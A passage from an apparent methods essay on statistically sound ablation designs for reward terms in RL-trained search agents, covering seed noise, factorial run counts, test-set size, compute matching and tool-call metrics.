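| 7 | 99% | 97% |

Scores from the same training run tend to move together, which lowers these probabilities, although the probability for a single term can't fall below 50%. Choosing the full reward because it scored best raises the probabilities again.

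A drop on every benchmark is better evidence, but it can also arise by chance. In *DAGent*, removing either term lowered all three scores, and Liu and colleagues rely on this consistency because they accept that the smaller differences are within seed noise. If the six comparisons were independent, chance would produce this pattern one time in 64. But the three scores for each ablation come from the same run, and all six comparisons use the same averages for the full reward. If the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, chance would produce the pattern almost 30% of the time. In the five-term ablation of *Synthesize and Reward*, 12 of 15 scores fell, but one lucky run of the full reward could likewise account for many of those drops.

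One remedy is to choose a single main measure before training, such as average accuracy over all test questions, and use the separate benchmark scores only to describe the results. The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. When Verma compared four ways of stabilising training, one method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps.

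### The smallest design that would settle one claim

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a retrieval reward improves a search agent that already has a format reward. The two might interact, so the designer trains four variants: neither reward, each one alone, and both. With three seeds per variant, this takes 12 runs. Half of them use the retrieval reward, so every run helps to estimate its average effect. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the standard error of that effect is 0.58 points, and a true effect of 2 points would usually stand out. The standard error of the interaction is 1.15 points, so the design would detect the interaction only if it were large. Three more runs with shuffled retrieval rewards would show whether the information in the reward matters.

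The test needs enough questions to match this precision. If two policies disagree on 20% of the questions, the sampling error of their difference is 4 percentage points with 125 questions and 1 point with 2,000. Every variant should use the same questions, chat format, system prompt and stopping step. The main measure should differ from both rewards. If a judge model marks the answers, a person should check a sample of them.

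Training compute also needs to match across the runs being compared, because a reward term that lengthens rollouts gives the policy more text to learn from. Raoof and colleagues faced this problem when supervised examples with at least five turns worked better than the rest but also contained about 45% more tokens. When they repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, the longer examples still did better, 18.0% to 14.5%.

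Accuracy alone can hide how a reward term affected tool use. Hu and colleagues gave three models supervised examples with one tool call, two or three calls, or at least four, respectively, then trained them all with the same answer-only reward. Final accuracy was 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%, but the models called a tool on 75%, 21% and 5% of the questions. Switching the tools off did not change the first model's accuracy and raised that of the other two by almost 3 points. Designers should also count calls per question, failed and repeated calls, and questions answered without a call, and test each model with its tools disabled.

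These counts need to be taken at several checkpoints, because an early comparison can rank two runs in the opposite order from a later one. In a longer pair of runs from the same study, at step 16 the model that started from the full example set called tools on 6.3% of questions, and the one that started from the smaller set did so on 2.9%. By step 64, the figures were 0.1% and 19.1%.

This design takes a lot of compute for large agents. The main reinforcement learning run by Raoof and colleagues took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, so 12 such runs would take more than 13,000. Testing every combination of five reward terms would require 32 variants, or 96 runs with three seeds each. With runs this large, most research groups can test one or two terms properly. A paper that proposes five would do better to make firm claims only about the full reward and treat its claims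 about individual terms as tentative.
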